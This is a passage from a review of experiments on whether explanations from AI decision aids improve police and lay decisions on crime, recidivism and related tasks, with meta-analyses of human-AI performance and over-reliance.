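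Every analyst without the descriptions misunderstood the search processes at some point. One ignored further connections between two people and dismissed a woman in the case as a "red herring". Another wrongly assumed that the word "connections" would return all indirect links, and then discounted an important potential suspect. These mistakes could matter in a real investigation, because an analyst may never return to a person they have ruled out.

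### How far ten analysts can take the argument

The sample was only ten analysts, and the statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and give half the p-value of a two-tailed test when the result falls in that direction. Two-tailed tests would have been safer, because earlier researchers had warned that extra information can burden users and harm their performance. The first three p-values would then have been .084, .010 and .018.

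The researchers also ran five tests, which increases the chance of a false positive. A common correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, giving .01. The reductions in misunderstanding and in long delays meet this threshold with the published p-values. With two-tailed tests, the result for misunderstanding is borderline and the result for delays does not meet it.

Long delays were rare. Hepenstal and colleagues report that 132 questions, more than 90% of the total, followed the previous one within three minutes, which leaves at most 14 longer gaps across all ten analysts. The researcher who operated Pan and talked to the analysts throughout knew which of them had the descriptions, and could have influenced the delays unintentionally. Using the same person for every session kept the operation of the software consistent but did not remove that risk.

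The coding raises a similar concern, because the paper mentions careful rules but not whether a second person checked the coding or whether the coders knew which group each remark came from. Analysts who had just read a description of the search process also had the vocabulary to discuss it, so they would probably have made more remarks that counted as understanding the system. The drop in misunderstanding is more persuasive, because a remark counted as misunderstanding only if the analyst was wrong about the system.

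Understanding the system didn't clearly lead to better conclusions. All ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported, and the groups understood the scenario about equally well. According to the researchers' timeline, analysts with descriptions finished sooner, but the paper reports no statistical test of the total time. Hepenstal and colleagues argue that the descriptions led to better informed hypotheses. The remarks about discounted suspects support this, but the experiment had no known answer to score the hypotheses against.

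### Why the results differ

None of the teams measured trust, understanding and decision accuracy together, so the findings overlap less than their conclusions suggest.

| | What the explanation covered | Trust | Understanding of the tool | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | The reason for one recommendation | No detectable effect | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Factors, confidence and a past case behind one recommendation | No detectable effect among the public; too few officers to tell | Not tested separately | No detectable effect, using assigned answers |
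| Hepenstal and colleagues | Goals and limits of the search | Not measured | Less misunderstanding | No known answer |

All these results could be true of a single tool. A description of the tool's limits might help users understand it without changing how much they trust it, and a sentence of justification might affect neither understanding nor trust. The findings on understanding come only from Pan, so they can't contradict the findings on trust from the Dutch officers.

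The explanations also served different purposes. The Dutch officers received an argument for going to a particular place, and they already knew enough about burglars and robbers to judge it. Pan's descriptions gave analysts facts about the software that they could not have worked out from the graph and that affected how to interpret a result. For example, once analysts knew that a search stopped at three links, they could treat an empty graph as "nothing within three links" and ask another question.

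This suggests that an explanation is more likely to improve a decision if it helps the user recognise when the output is unreliable. An explanation that sounds equally good for right and wrong recommendations can't do that. The idea fits the three experiments, but none tested it, and their results could also differ because of the small sample or the researcher's role in the Pan study.

This idea is a reason to tell custody officers using a tool like HART that its forecasts use only Durham's records. An officer who knew that a suspect had recently moved from another county would then have a reason to check the national database. A bar showing that "previous offences" had lowered the forecast would be less helpful, because it would look the same whether the suspect had no record or only one elsewhere.

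Pan's limits were easy to describe, however, because the researchers had restricted it to ten processes for the experiment, with simple rules such as "up to three links". A random forest has no such rule separating its good forecasts from its bad ones. To learn where it tends to fail, developers would have to study its errors on cases with known answers, as they would for a police version of Minerva.

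The choices available to users may also matter. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) argues that an explanation should ideally help an officer decide whether to follow a recommendation, reject it or cross-check it. It treats explanation as one of several influences on appropriate reliance. Two of the three researchers had worked on the escape-route experiment, in which officers could only follow or reject a recommendation. Pan's users could cross-check a result by rewording the question, and the descriptions indicated when this was worth doing.

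### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have used larger samples of serving officers or more realistic police software, but have not combined these with a test of whether explanations improve decisions. In *Current Status and Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Application in Police Law Enforcement* (2025), Sha, Zhang and colleagues presented 200 serving officers in China with police tasks and an AI system of low, medium or high transparency. Some tasks, such as analysing fraud, were objective, meaning that they involved measurable facts, while others, such as mediating a dispute, were subjective.

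Sha and colleagues conclude that moderate transparency can increase officers' trust and willingness to use AI, and can reduce the influence of task type. Their summary describes that influence inconsistently, linking greater willingness first to subjective tasks and then to objective ones. The experiment measured attitudes, not the accuracy of decisions, so it could not show whether moderately transparent AI deserved the extra trust.

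Face matching would allow a better test, because researchers know whether two photographs show the same person. Existing experiments mostly vary the label or score beside a face, without explaining how the software produced it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes earlier work in which a fictitious algorithm labelled 60% of trials correctly and 20% incorrectly, and left the rest unresolved. Participants tended to follow the labels, even the wrong ones, and even after being told to ignore them. This is direct evidence of over-reliance, but it doesn't show whether an explanation would have reduced it.

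An Italian experiment used the layout of the face recognition system that the country's police use to search for suspects. The system returns a list of 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage, and the operator decides whether any of them is a match. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, showed lists to 180 untrained people. Some lists did not contain the right person, and on those, participants made fewer false identifications when several faces appeared together on a grid than when the faces appeared one at a time or in a column of four.

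The layout of a screen can therefore affect accuracy without explaining anything. Naser and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the similarity percentages and whether they were told to ignore them. But a percentage doesn't show which parts of two faces the software rated as similar, or whether poor lighting made the comparison unreliable. The participants were not police officers, although the researchers point out that most operators of such systems are not experts in face matching either.

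### Testing whether limits help

A follow-up experiment could bring the separate findings together by giving serving officers a classifier's recommendations on cases with known answers. Each officer would see one of four displays, chosen at random: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with feature bars, the recommendation with a statement of the classifier's known limits, or all three. Officers would record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation and could request one more piece of information before deciding.

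The researchers would need to include some wrong recommendations that officers could catch by reading the statement of limits carefully, such as forecasts for suspects with long records in another county. They would also need to include errors that the statement didn't cover. Otherwise, the design would favour the statement, just as the design of the hotspot experiment gave explanations little chance to help. Correct recommendations in cases affected by the limits would show whether the statement also made officers reject good advice.

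Such an experiment might need about 136 officers, close to the 124 that Selten and colleagues recruited through four local departments. This estimate assumes that officers follow 60% of wrong recommendations without the statement of limits, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% with it. They would need about 170 wrong recommendations with the statement and 170 without it. If each officer saw 20 cases, four of them with wrong recommendations, that would mean about 43 officers per group. If decisions by the same officer had a correlation of 0.2, it would mean about 68 per group, or 136 in total.

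## Experiments with people outside the police on crime and reoffending data

Police volunteers are scarce, so most controlled experiments on crime predictions that come with explanations use online workers, students and civil servants. Researchers typically show them short profiles of American defendants and ask who will offend again. Many of the profiles come from a file of COMPAS cases on about 7,000 people, which ProPublica, an American news organisation, used in a 2016 investigation. A profile gives the defendant's age, sex, race, current charge and previous offences. Researchers check the participants' predictions against the defendant's record over the next two years.

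*Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) cites an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which neither lay people nor the COMPAS risk tool predicted reoffending well. COMPAS was right about 65.2% of defendants. The pooled votes of many lay people on each defendant were right about 67.0% when the profile left out race and 66.5% when it included race, and neither figure differed significantly from the tool's. Individual participants averaged about 63%.

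Few experiments on this task include all three groups needed for a fair test: no advice, advice alone, and advice with an explanation.

### Advice with and without a reason

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used all three groups. They gave each of 300 online workers 50 cases, either COMPAS defendants or people from a census to be classed as having a high or low income. Each combination of data set and type of advice had 50 workers. The explanation was a short rule, such as this invented one: "under 25 and more than four earlier offences, therefore will reoffend". The software looks for conditions that are enough to determine the classifier's output for the case, whatever the other features are. Participants found out after each case whether they had been right.

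On the reoffending cases, people without advice were right 63.7% of the time and the classifier about 69%. Neither advice alone nor advice with an explanation made a detectable difference to people's accuracy (p > .75 for every comparison). On the income cases, where the classifier was right about 84% of the time, people were more accurate with either kind of advice than with none, but adding an explanation made no detectable difference (p = .28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group given advice alone, they could have credited the explanation with an improvement that came from the advice.

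The reoffending result is weaker evidence than it looks. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored only about 5.5 percentage points above the unaided group. With 50 people per group, and assuming scores varied as much as they did in the unaided group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. It would probably not have detected the effect of a rule display that produced half the available gain.

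Showing people the rules may also have done harm, though the evidence is weak. Ten of the 50 people who saw unexplained advice on reoffending were more accurate than the classifier, compared with three of the 50 who saw the rules. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Chance could account for the difference (p is about .07 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Participants followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, but they did this equally well without the rules.

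### Feature lists and counterfactuals

Rules are only one kind of display. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested two of the methods described earlier, SHAP and counterfactuals, on COMPAS defendants. Their 559 online workers each rated the risk of 30 defendants from 0 to 10. One group saw only the profiles and another also saw the model's score. The remaining four groups saw the score with one of these explanations:

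- every feature, sorted by SHAP into those that raised the score and those that lowered it
- only the most influential feature in each direction
- three altered profiles that would have flipped the model's verdict, with changes to any feature
- three such profiles with changes only to age, earlier convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

The researchers scored each rating as 1 − (f − o)², where f is the rating as a probability (a 7 becomes 0.7) and o is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. The model's average score was 0.80. The last column below shows how far each group's average score moved from the unaided group's towards the model's.

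| What participants saw with the profile | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and all features | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and top feature each way | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and counterfactuals, any feature | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and counterfactuals, three features | 0.74 | 38% |

All four groups that saw explanations did better than the unaided group but slightly worse than the group that saw only the score.

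Under the scoring formula, someone who answered 5 for every defendant would score exactly 0.75, because (0.5 − o)² is 0.25 whatever the outcome. From the figures in the table, the unaided group's average works out at about 0.71, so its members would have scored higher on average by answering 5 every time. Some of the benefit of the advice may have come from making people's ratings less extreme.

When the model's score pointed the wrong way, people who saw the any-feature counterfactuals did better than those who saw only the score (p < .05). They did no better over all 30 defendants, so losses on the model's correct scores presumably offset the gain. A display that makes people discount every recommendation would produce this pattern, so the improvement on wrong scores may not show appropriate reliance.

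The counterfactuals also drew the most specific complaints. One worker objected that they showed what would have changed the algorithm's decision, but not the reasons for the decision it had made. Another gave up on them because they involved implausible numbers of convictions or extreme differences in age. The software generated them at random within broad limits that allowed ages up to 96.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that every group shown a score, including the one given no explanation, gave the model more weight when it had been more accurate on the cases they saw. Participants' confidence in their own performance had no detectable relation to how well they had done in any of these groups. Those who found the explanations more useful did not make better predictions either, so a questionnaire may not show whether a police display improves judgement.

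### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Explanations may work better when people know something about the subject. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared 782 participants' predictions about reoffending with 561 participants' predictions about the main tree species in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending.

All participants saw the classifier's prediction. One group saw no explanation, and each of the others saw either a ranking of features for the whole model, the contribution of each feature to each prediction, the most similar past cases, or counterfactuals. For each of 32 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw the prediction and then gave a final answer. This order recorded each person's judgement before the advice, which Alufaisan and Ibrahim's designs did not do.

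Wang and Yin looked for three benefits: better understanding of the model, awareness of when it was uncertain, and trust that matched its correctness. With only two possible answers, the third amounts to the accuracy of the final decision. They conclude that the effects differed greatly between the two tasks. On the reoffending task, feature contributions produced more of these benefits than the other displays did, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve the match between trust and correctness. On the forest task, many of the displays produced none of the benefits.

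This is the most favourable result for feature attribution on reoffending data, although a display can meet more of these aims without improving decisions. Differences in design may explain part of the contrast with Ibrahim's results. Wang and Yin had about 156 people per group on the reoffending task, compared with about 93 in Ibrahim's study, and people who have just committed to an answer may look harder at a reason to change it.

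### What-if displays and unfamiliar defendants

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested a what-if panel with 1,296 online workers on COMPAS data and the same number on a second set of American records. The second task was to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date.

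The simpler display coloured each of the seven features to show which way it pushed the prediction. The what-if version added sliders and menus for editing the profile, and a table of the features' weights. Groups of 216 people saw different combinations of these displays during practice and the test, and one group worked unaided throughout. Everyone who saw predictions also saw coloured features, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

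Liu, Lai and Tan also included defendants unlike those in the training data. Researchers usually test people on similar defendants, which makes the classifier look better. In this study, they trained the classifiers only on defendants aged 25 or over (26 or over for COMPAS), and half the test cases were younger. A police force has the same kind of mismatch when it buys a model trained on another force's records, or keeps using one after local crime has changed.

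| Correct predictions | People unaided | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial records, familiar ages | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial records, younger defendants | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS, familiar ages | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| COMPAS, younger defendants | 54.5% | 56.1% |

The researchers balanced the test cases so that guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers did barely better than that on the younger defendants.

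No display made people detectably more or less accurate on either set of records. With advice, participants still did worse than the classifier alone on familiar cases. On younger defendants they roughly matched it, mainly because the classifier was much less accurate for that group. The what-if panel did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions. On the pretrial records, people who had the panel in both practice and test agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group. For defendants of familiar ages, they agreed with wrong predictions significantly more often than with right ones. People given the same seven facts as a classifier are probably misled by the same cases.

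Liu and colleagues see some promise in the unfamiliar cases, because participants agreed with fewer of the classifier's mistakes about younger defendants. They suggest that people are better at recognising obvious errors in such cases. But on the pretrial records, the same drop appeared among unaided participants, whose guesses matched the classifier's less often. They could not have been recognising its errors, because they never saw its predictions.

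Participants were more likely to call the assistance useful when it was interactive, although interactivity did not measurably help them. On the COMPAS task, people who had used the interactive panel were more likely to name race and sex as important to their decisions, and less likely to name the seriousness of the charge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that race is correlated with recorded reoffending in these data, so this does not prove prejudice. But letting users change a defendant's race, as the experimental panel did, encourages them to consider it. The researchers say that race and gender should not be in a deployed tool.

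### Race and fairness

Green and Chen did much of the early work on how people use risk scores for defendants of different races. In *Disparate Interactions*, an experiment published in 2019, the scores raised online workers' estimates of risk more for black defendants than for white ones. So even a score that treated both groups alike could have unequal effects once people decided how much weight to give it. Green and Chen also tested explanations in further experiments on reoffending and loans. In their review, Alufaisan and colleagues list these experiments among the studies in which explanations added nothing to the prediction alone.

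Ibrahim and colleagues used Green and Chen's methods and expected to find the same racial pattern, but found little sign of it. The profiles showed each defendant's race, but the model did not use it. In every group that saw the model's score, participants lowered that score more for black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points on the ten-point scale when participants saw only the score, and as much as 0.59 when they also saw the any-feature counterfactuals. Some participants wrote that they expected algorithms to be biased against black people, and one described lowering the scores for that reason.

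The two results suggest that people's corrections depend on both the display and what they have heard about algorithms. Participants who adjusted for bias were reacting to a general belief rather than to evidence about this model. Their adjustments did not vary with how unfair the model had been on the cases they saw.

Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations help people notice unfairness. They gave about 160 online workers one of four styles of explanation for a model trained on real data, and asked how fair its decisions were. Some of the unfairness came from biased data and affected the whole model, while some affected only particular cases. Both the style of explanation and participants' existing opinions about algorithms changed their judgements. The experiment had no group without an explanation and did not measure the accuracy of decisions about defendants. The results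 are relevant to a force choosing a display for an audit, but they provide little evidence about whether explanations would improve a custody officer's decisions.

People may also accept advice more readily when it fits their prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, described in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second, they were more inclined to accept advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern.

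The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, so it would be rash to conclude that officials are less biased than the public. The experiments tested which advice people accept, not whether a visual explanation would strengthen or weaken the effect of a stereotype.

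### Explanations that raise citizens' trust

The clearest positive effects of explanation in this area are on trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes two survey experiments with representative samples, using a mock-up of a system that the Dutch police offer to the public. The first, with 717 people, compared explanations of the procedure, of the reasons for the recommendation, and of both. Each raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for how participants could get the result they wanted.

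Explanations in any form strengthened trust across the two experiments. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the effort the authorities have made, regardless of what the explanation contains. That would help a police force that wants the public to use a sound service, but explanations would then also raise trust in wrong recommendations, which would not help people reject poor advice. The experiments concerned trust and willingness to follow recommendations, not the share of good and bad recommendations that people accepted.

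By contrast, the police officers in Selten and colleagues' study showed no detectable increase in trust when the system gave a reason. This may be because officers choosing where to intercept a burglar have their own views on how burglars behave, while a member of the public using a police website usually has little basis for an independent opinion. The officer sample was also much smaller, at 124, so the study could have missed a modest effect that was visible among citizens.

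| Study | Display | Accuracy of decisions measured | Better than unexplained advice | Better than no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alufaisan and colleagues | Rules | Yes | Not detectably | Not detectably on reoffending; yes on income |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | SHAP lists, counterfactuals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wang and Yin | Feature rankings and contributions, similar cases, counterfactuals | Yes, as trust that matched correctness | Depended on display and subject | No separate group |
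| Liu and colleagues | Coloured features, what-if panel | Yes | Not tested | Not detectably on reoffending |
| Green and Chen | Explanations of risk scores | Yes | No | Not a test of the explanation itself |
| Dodge and colleagues | Four styles | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | No explanation tested | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dutch citizen experiments | Procedure, reasons, instructions | No | Raised trust | Not tested |

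### What newer work changes

More recent experiments have mostly used other tasks. In 2025, Mehrotra and colleagues found that lay people chose patrol hotspots no better with explanations, which agrees with the reoffending results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two older experiments on text and found that explanations reliably improved decisions in one of them, where people had to spot deceptive writing.

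These results narrow the earlier conclusion but do not overturn it. When software highlights a phrase in a suspicious review, the reader can judge whether the phrase sounds false, but when it highlights "three earlier offences", the reader learns only that the number mattered and has nothing else to inspect. Police work includes both kinds of task. An analyst who sorts crime reports has the text to check, so explanations may help more with that job than the poor results with defendant profiles suggest.

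Testing whether people understand the classifier instead does not solve this problem. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results on substitute tasks, such as guessing the classifier's output, did not predict results on the actual decisions.

### From online workers to police officers

Bruijnes and colleagues criticise both general laboratory studies and studies grounded in one application. Laboratory studies can recruit hundreds of people and control what they see, but leave out most of the setting in which an officer decides. Applied studies keep more of that setting, but their findings may depend on one tool or team. Drawing on research at the Dutch police's AI laboratory, Bruijnes and colleagues propose a model for working out which characteristics of the person and the task favour appropriate reliance in a given organisation.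 On this view, whether results from online workers "transfer" is too broad a question, and it is better to ask which conditions differ and in which direction each difference would move the result.

The best direct comparison of people with different levels of expertise comes from Catalonia, where the prison authorities use a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (first circulated in 2022), Portela and colleagues tested a machine learning version of the tool on online workers and on a second group, made up of students and practitioners of data science, criminology or social work and professionals who used RisCanvi. Everyone's predictions tended to be more accurate with the algorithm's support, but only the second group improved significantly compared with the online workers. In focus groups,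 the professionals rejected full automation but saw a use for the tool in training and in checking difficult cases.

This suggests that experiments with online workers may underestimate what trained people gain from advice. It doesn't establish that they gain from an explanation, because the main comparison was between support and no support. Expertise could also make an explanation less effective. In a pilot for Liu's experiment, the classifier associated violent charges with good behaviour before trial, and participants rejected this pattern because it seemed backwards. The researchers guess that defendants facing serious consequences take more care. An officer who has dealt with violent suspects for years might already know about the pattern, or might reject it even more firmly.

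Alufaisan's participants received $4 for a session with a median length of 18 minutes, and Ibrahim's received $2.40. Neither paper mentions a penalty for wrong answers, and the participants never met the defendant. A custody officer, by contrast, may have to defend a release to an inquiry. That could make officers check more carefully, or accept the score as the safer choice, since an officer who overrules a "high" forecast takes the blame if the forecast proves right. An online experiment could pay people for correct answers, but could not easily reproduce this uneven blame.

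Including practice, Alufaisan's participants spent about 18 seconds on each case. Officers often have longer, but they also face interruptions and have other suspects to assess. Extra time would probably have changed little in the experiment, where participants had only a handful of facts to consider and slower participants were no more accurate on the reoffending cases. Time matters more with a full case file, because an officer who notices a feature that looks wrong needs time to check it against the record.

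The most important difference from police work is that, in most of these experiments, participants had no information about the defendant beyond what the classifier was given. They could improve on its forecasts only by interpreting the same few facts better, which a classifier trained on thousands of cases does well. Police officers may know that a suspect has just lost a home or that an intelligence report named the wrong brother. A display that listed the model's inputs could then help an officer see that the forecast didn't account for this.

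Researchers could test this cheaply by withholding one useful feature from the classifier and giving it to every participant. If people who saw the list of inputs adjusted the forecast more accurately than people who saw only the forecast, the list would have a benefit that ordinary reoffending experiments cannot detect. Ibrahim's profiles included two facts that the model lacked, race and gender, but nobody would want an officer to use them.

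### Rearrest is not reoffending

All the accuracy figures for American defendants depend on recorded outcomes. These miss people who reoffend without being caught and wrongly count people arrested for something they didn't do as reoffenders. The pretrial records also treat a missed court date and a new arrest as the same outcome. They include outcomes only for defendants whom a court released, since nobody knows what the others would have done.

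The time period can also affect whether a judgement counts as correct. Ibrahim's participants estimated the chance of another crime "before trial", while the other experiments with the COMPAS file use an outcome measured over two years. Someone who judged the shorter period correctly could be marked wrong over the longer one.

If recording errors were random, they would mostly hide real effects. Suppose a fraction e of the recorded outcomes is wrong, regardless of who the defendant is. With two possible answers, a participant whose true accuracy is a will appear to have an accuracy of

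a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

Any difference in accuracy between two groups therefore shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size, where e is the share of outcomes that are wrong. If 20% of the outcomes are wrong, a display that truly improves accuracy by 5 points will appear to improve it by 3. This makes the small experiments above even less able to rule out a useful effect.

However, errors in police records are unlikely to be random. In an invented example, 50 of 100 released people commit a new offence in each of two areas, but police patrol one area more heavily and arrest 60% of those who reoffend there, compared with 30% in the other.

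| | Heavily patrolled area | Lightly patrolled area |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 50 |
| People rearrested | 30 | 15 |
| Recorded accuracy of someone who identifies every reoffender | 80% | 65% |
| Recorded accuracy of someone who answers "no" every time | 70% | 85% |

When predictions are scored against arrests in the lightly patrolled area, a person who never predicts an offence scores higher than one who predicts every offence correctly. A classifier trained on these arrests would learn to give lower scores there, and a feature display would show this to the user. Participants who copied the pattern would do better in the experiment but judge people less accurately. An officer who knew about the patrols and corrected for them would appear to be misusing the tool.

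Random assignment does not solve this problem, because it makes the groups comparable but does not correct errors in the answers used for scoring. Using convictions instead of arrests would remove some mistaken arrests but miss even more offences. Researchers testing displays would do better to use police tasks where the answer does not depend on who was arrested, such as matching photographs of known people or sorting reports that several trained readers have classified independently. They would learn less about forecasting reoffending, but could be more confident that a higher score meant a better decision.

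## Pooled results and designs meant to reduce over-reliance

Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments, so they can detect smaller effects than any of the experiments described so far could. Several now cover people who make decisions with AI advice, including doctors, students and online workers.

Because the experiments measure performance in different ways, meta-analysts convert each result to a common scale, usually Hedges' g:

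g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation of individual scores.

The effect size g includes a slight correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.2 means a difference of 2 points.

### People with advice, compared with the better of the two alone

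*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

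When the AI is better than the person, this stricter comparison tests whether users correct more mistakes than they introduce, as set out earlier. On average they did not (g = −0.54). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found both patterns in one experiment, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

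| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Out of 100 hotel reviews, participants introduced four more mistakes than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but it matters for policing. Forecasting reoffending looks more like the hotel review task, because people tend to be slightly less accurate than the classifiers. Linking crimes may be more like the bird task if an experienced analyst notices details in a report that the software misses.

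Explanations made no significant difference. Compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, the average effect was −0.25 across the 142 effects from conditions with an explanation and −0.21 across the 228 from conditions without one. But this comparison is mostly between different experiments, so if researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, the difficulty could have hidden a benefit.

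The results also varied widely, and chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation. An average over such different tasks can't predict how a particular police display will perform. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the baseline is whichever of the people or the AI scored higher alone. When the two are about equally good, the higher score in a given experiment is partly luck.

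The pooled analysis could not have included any of the three police and intelligence experiments described earlier, because two used tasks with no correct answers and the hotspot experiment appeared too late, in 2025.

### What explanations add to advice

A fairer estimate comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to receive the same advice with or without an explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled such comparisons, which involved 7,706 participants. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) Explanations improved accuracy by a g of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be less than one extra correct decision in 100. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, far more than any of the experiments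 with crime data had.

Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants the researchers excluded afterwards. The estimated effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

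Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Differences of this size between the types could easily be chance (p = .49), so they give designers little reason to prefer feature attributions to counterfactuals.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Pooled effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 |
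| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Haag | Advice with explanations, against no advice | 0.52 |
| Haag | Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 |

The newest pooled result is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for papers, select them and extract the data. This produced 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

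This does not contradict Haag's result, because the gain is relative to people with no AI. Explanations may have accompanied better advice, which could account for the gain. The researchers call the finding exploratory and say it does not establish cause. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the analysis provides little evidence about a tool like HART. The human checks of the AI agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage.

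The results for trust are clearer. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. A display that hardly improved decisions would therefore often still score well on a trust questionnaire.

### More detail, fewer errors noticed

Small average effects could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some ways and harm in others. Experiments on why displays fail support the second possibility.

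Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price. Others also saw the weight the model gave to each feature and how these added up to the price. The model used either two features or eight. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in all.

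People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes. In one case, the model priced an apartment far too high because it had an unusual combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants with less information on the screen were more likely to notice the mistake. The researchers attribute the failure to correct such mistakes to information overload, and a message pointing out the unusual features reduced the problem.

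This finding weakens the argument that readable models solve the problem, because the model was a simple weighted sum and participants understood it better. A custody officer looking at 34 correctly drawn bars could similarly overlook a suspect's impossible date of birth. A warning about that field might be more useful than the bars.

### Charts that specialists misread

Training in data analysis does not protect users from misreading the displays. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two common tools, including SHAP, and surveyed another 197. The researchers had planted typical faults in the data. In one case, they replaced the ages of some people with high incomes with the average age, 38. The model therefore learned that being exactly 38 was a sign of a high income, which was visible in the charts.

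The spike at 38 should have prompted the data scientists to check the data. But they tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some made up plausible reasons for suspicious patterns. A police analyst could do the same with a spike at midnight in recorded burglary times, which might only mean that officers enter 00:00 when nobody knows the time.

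In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave such tools to some of 119 machine learning practitioners but not others. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, meaning that people with limited time and attention stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. On this view, a neat chart does harm because users feel they have finished and stop checking.

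### Reasons that persuade whether the advice is right or wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants, which gave each a good chance of correcting the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

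One possible reason is that the explanations added little new information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed an experiment on the same kind of review task and found that none of the explanations gave participants much beyond what they could already get from the text and the AI's prediction. Highlighting a word in a short review, for example, only repeats text the participant has already read.

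The effect also appears in newer work. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press report on research into screening innovations, narrative explanations can stop people from overriding a recommendation when they should.

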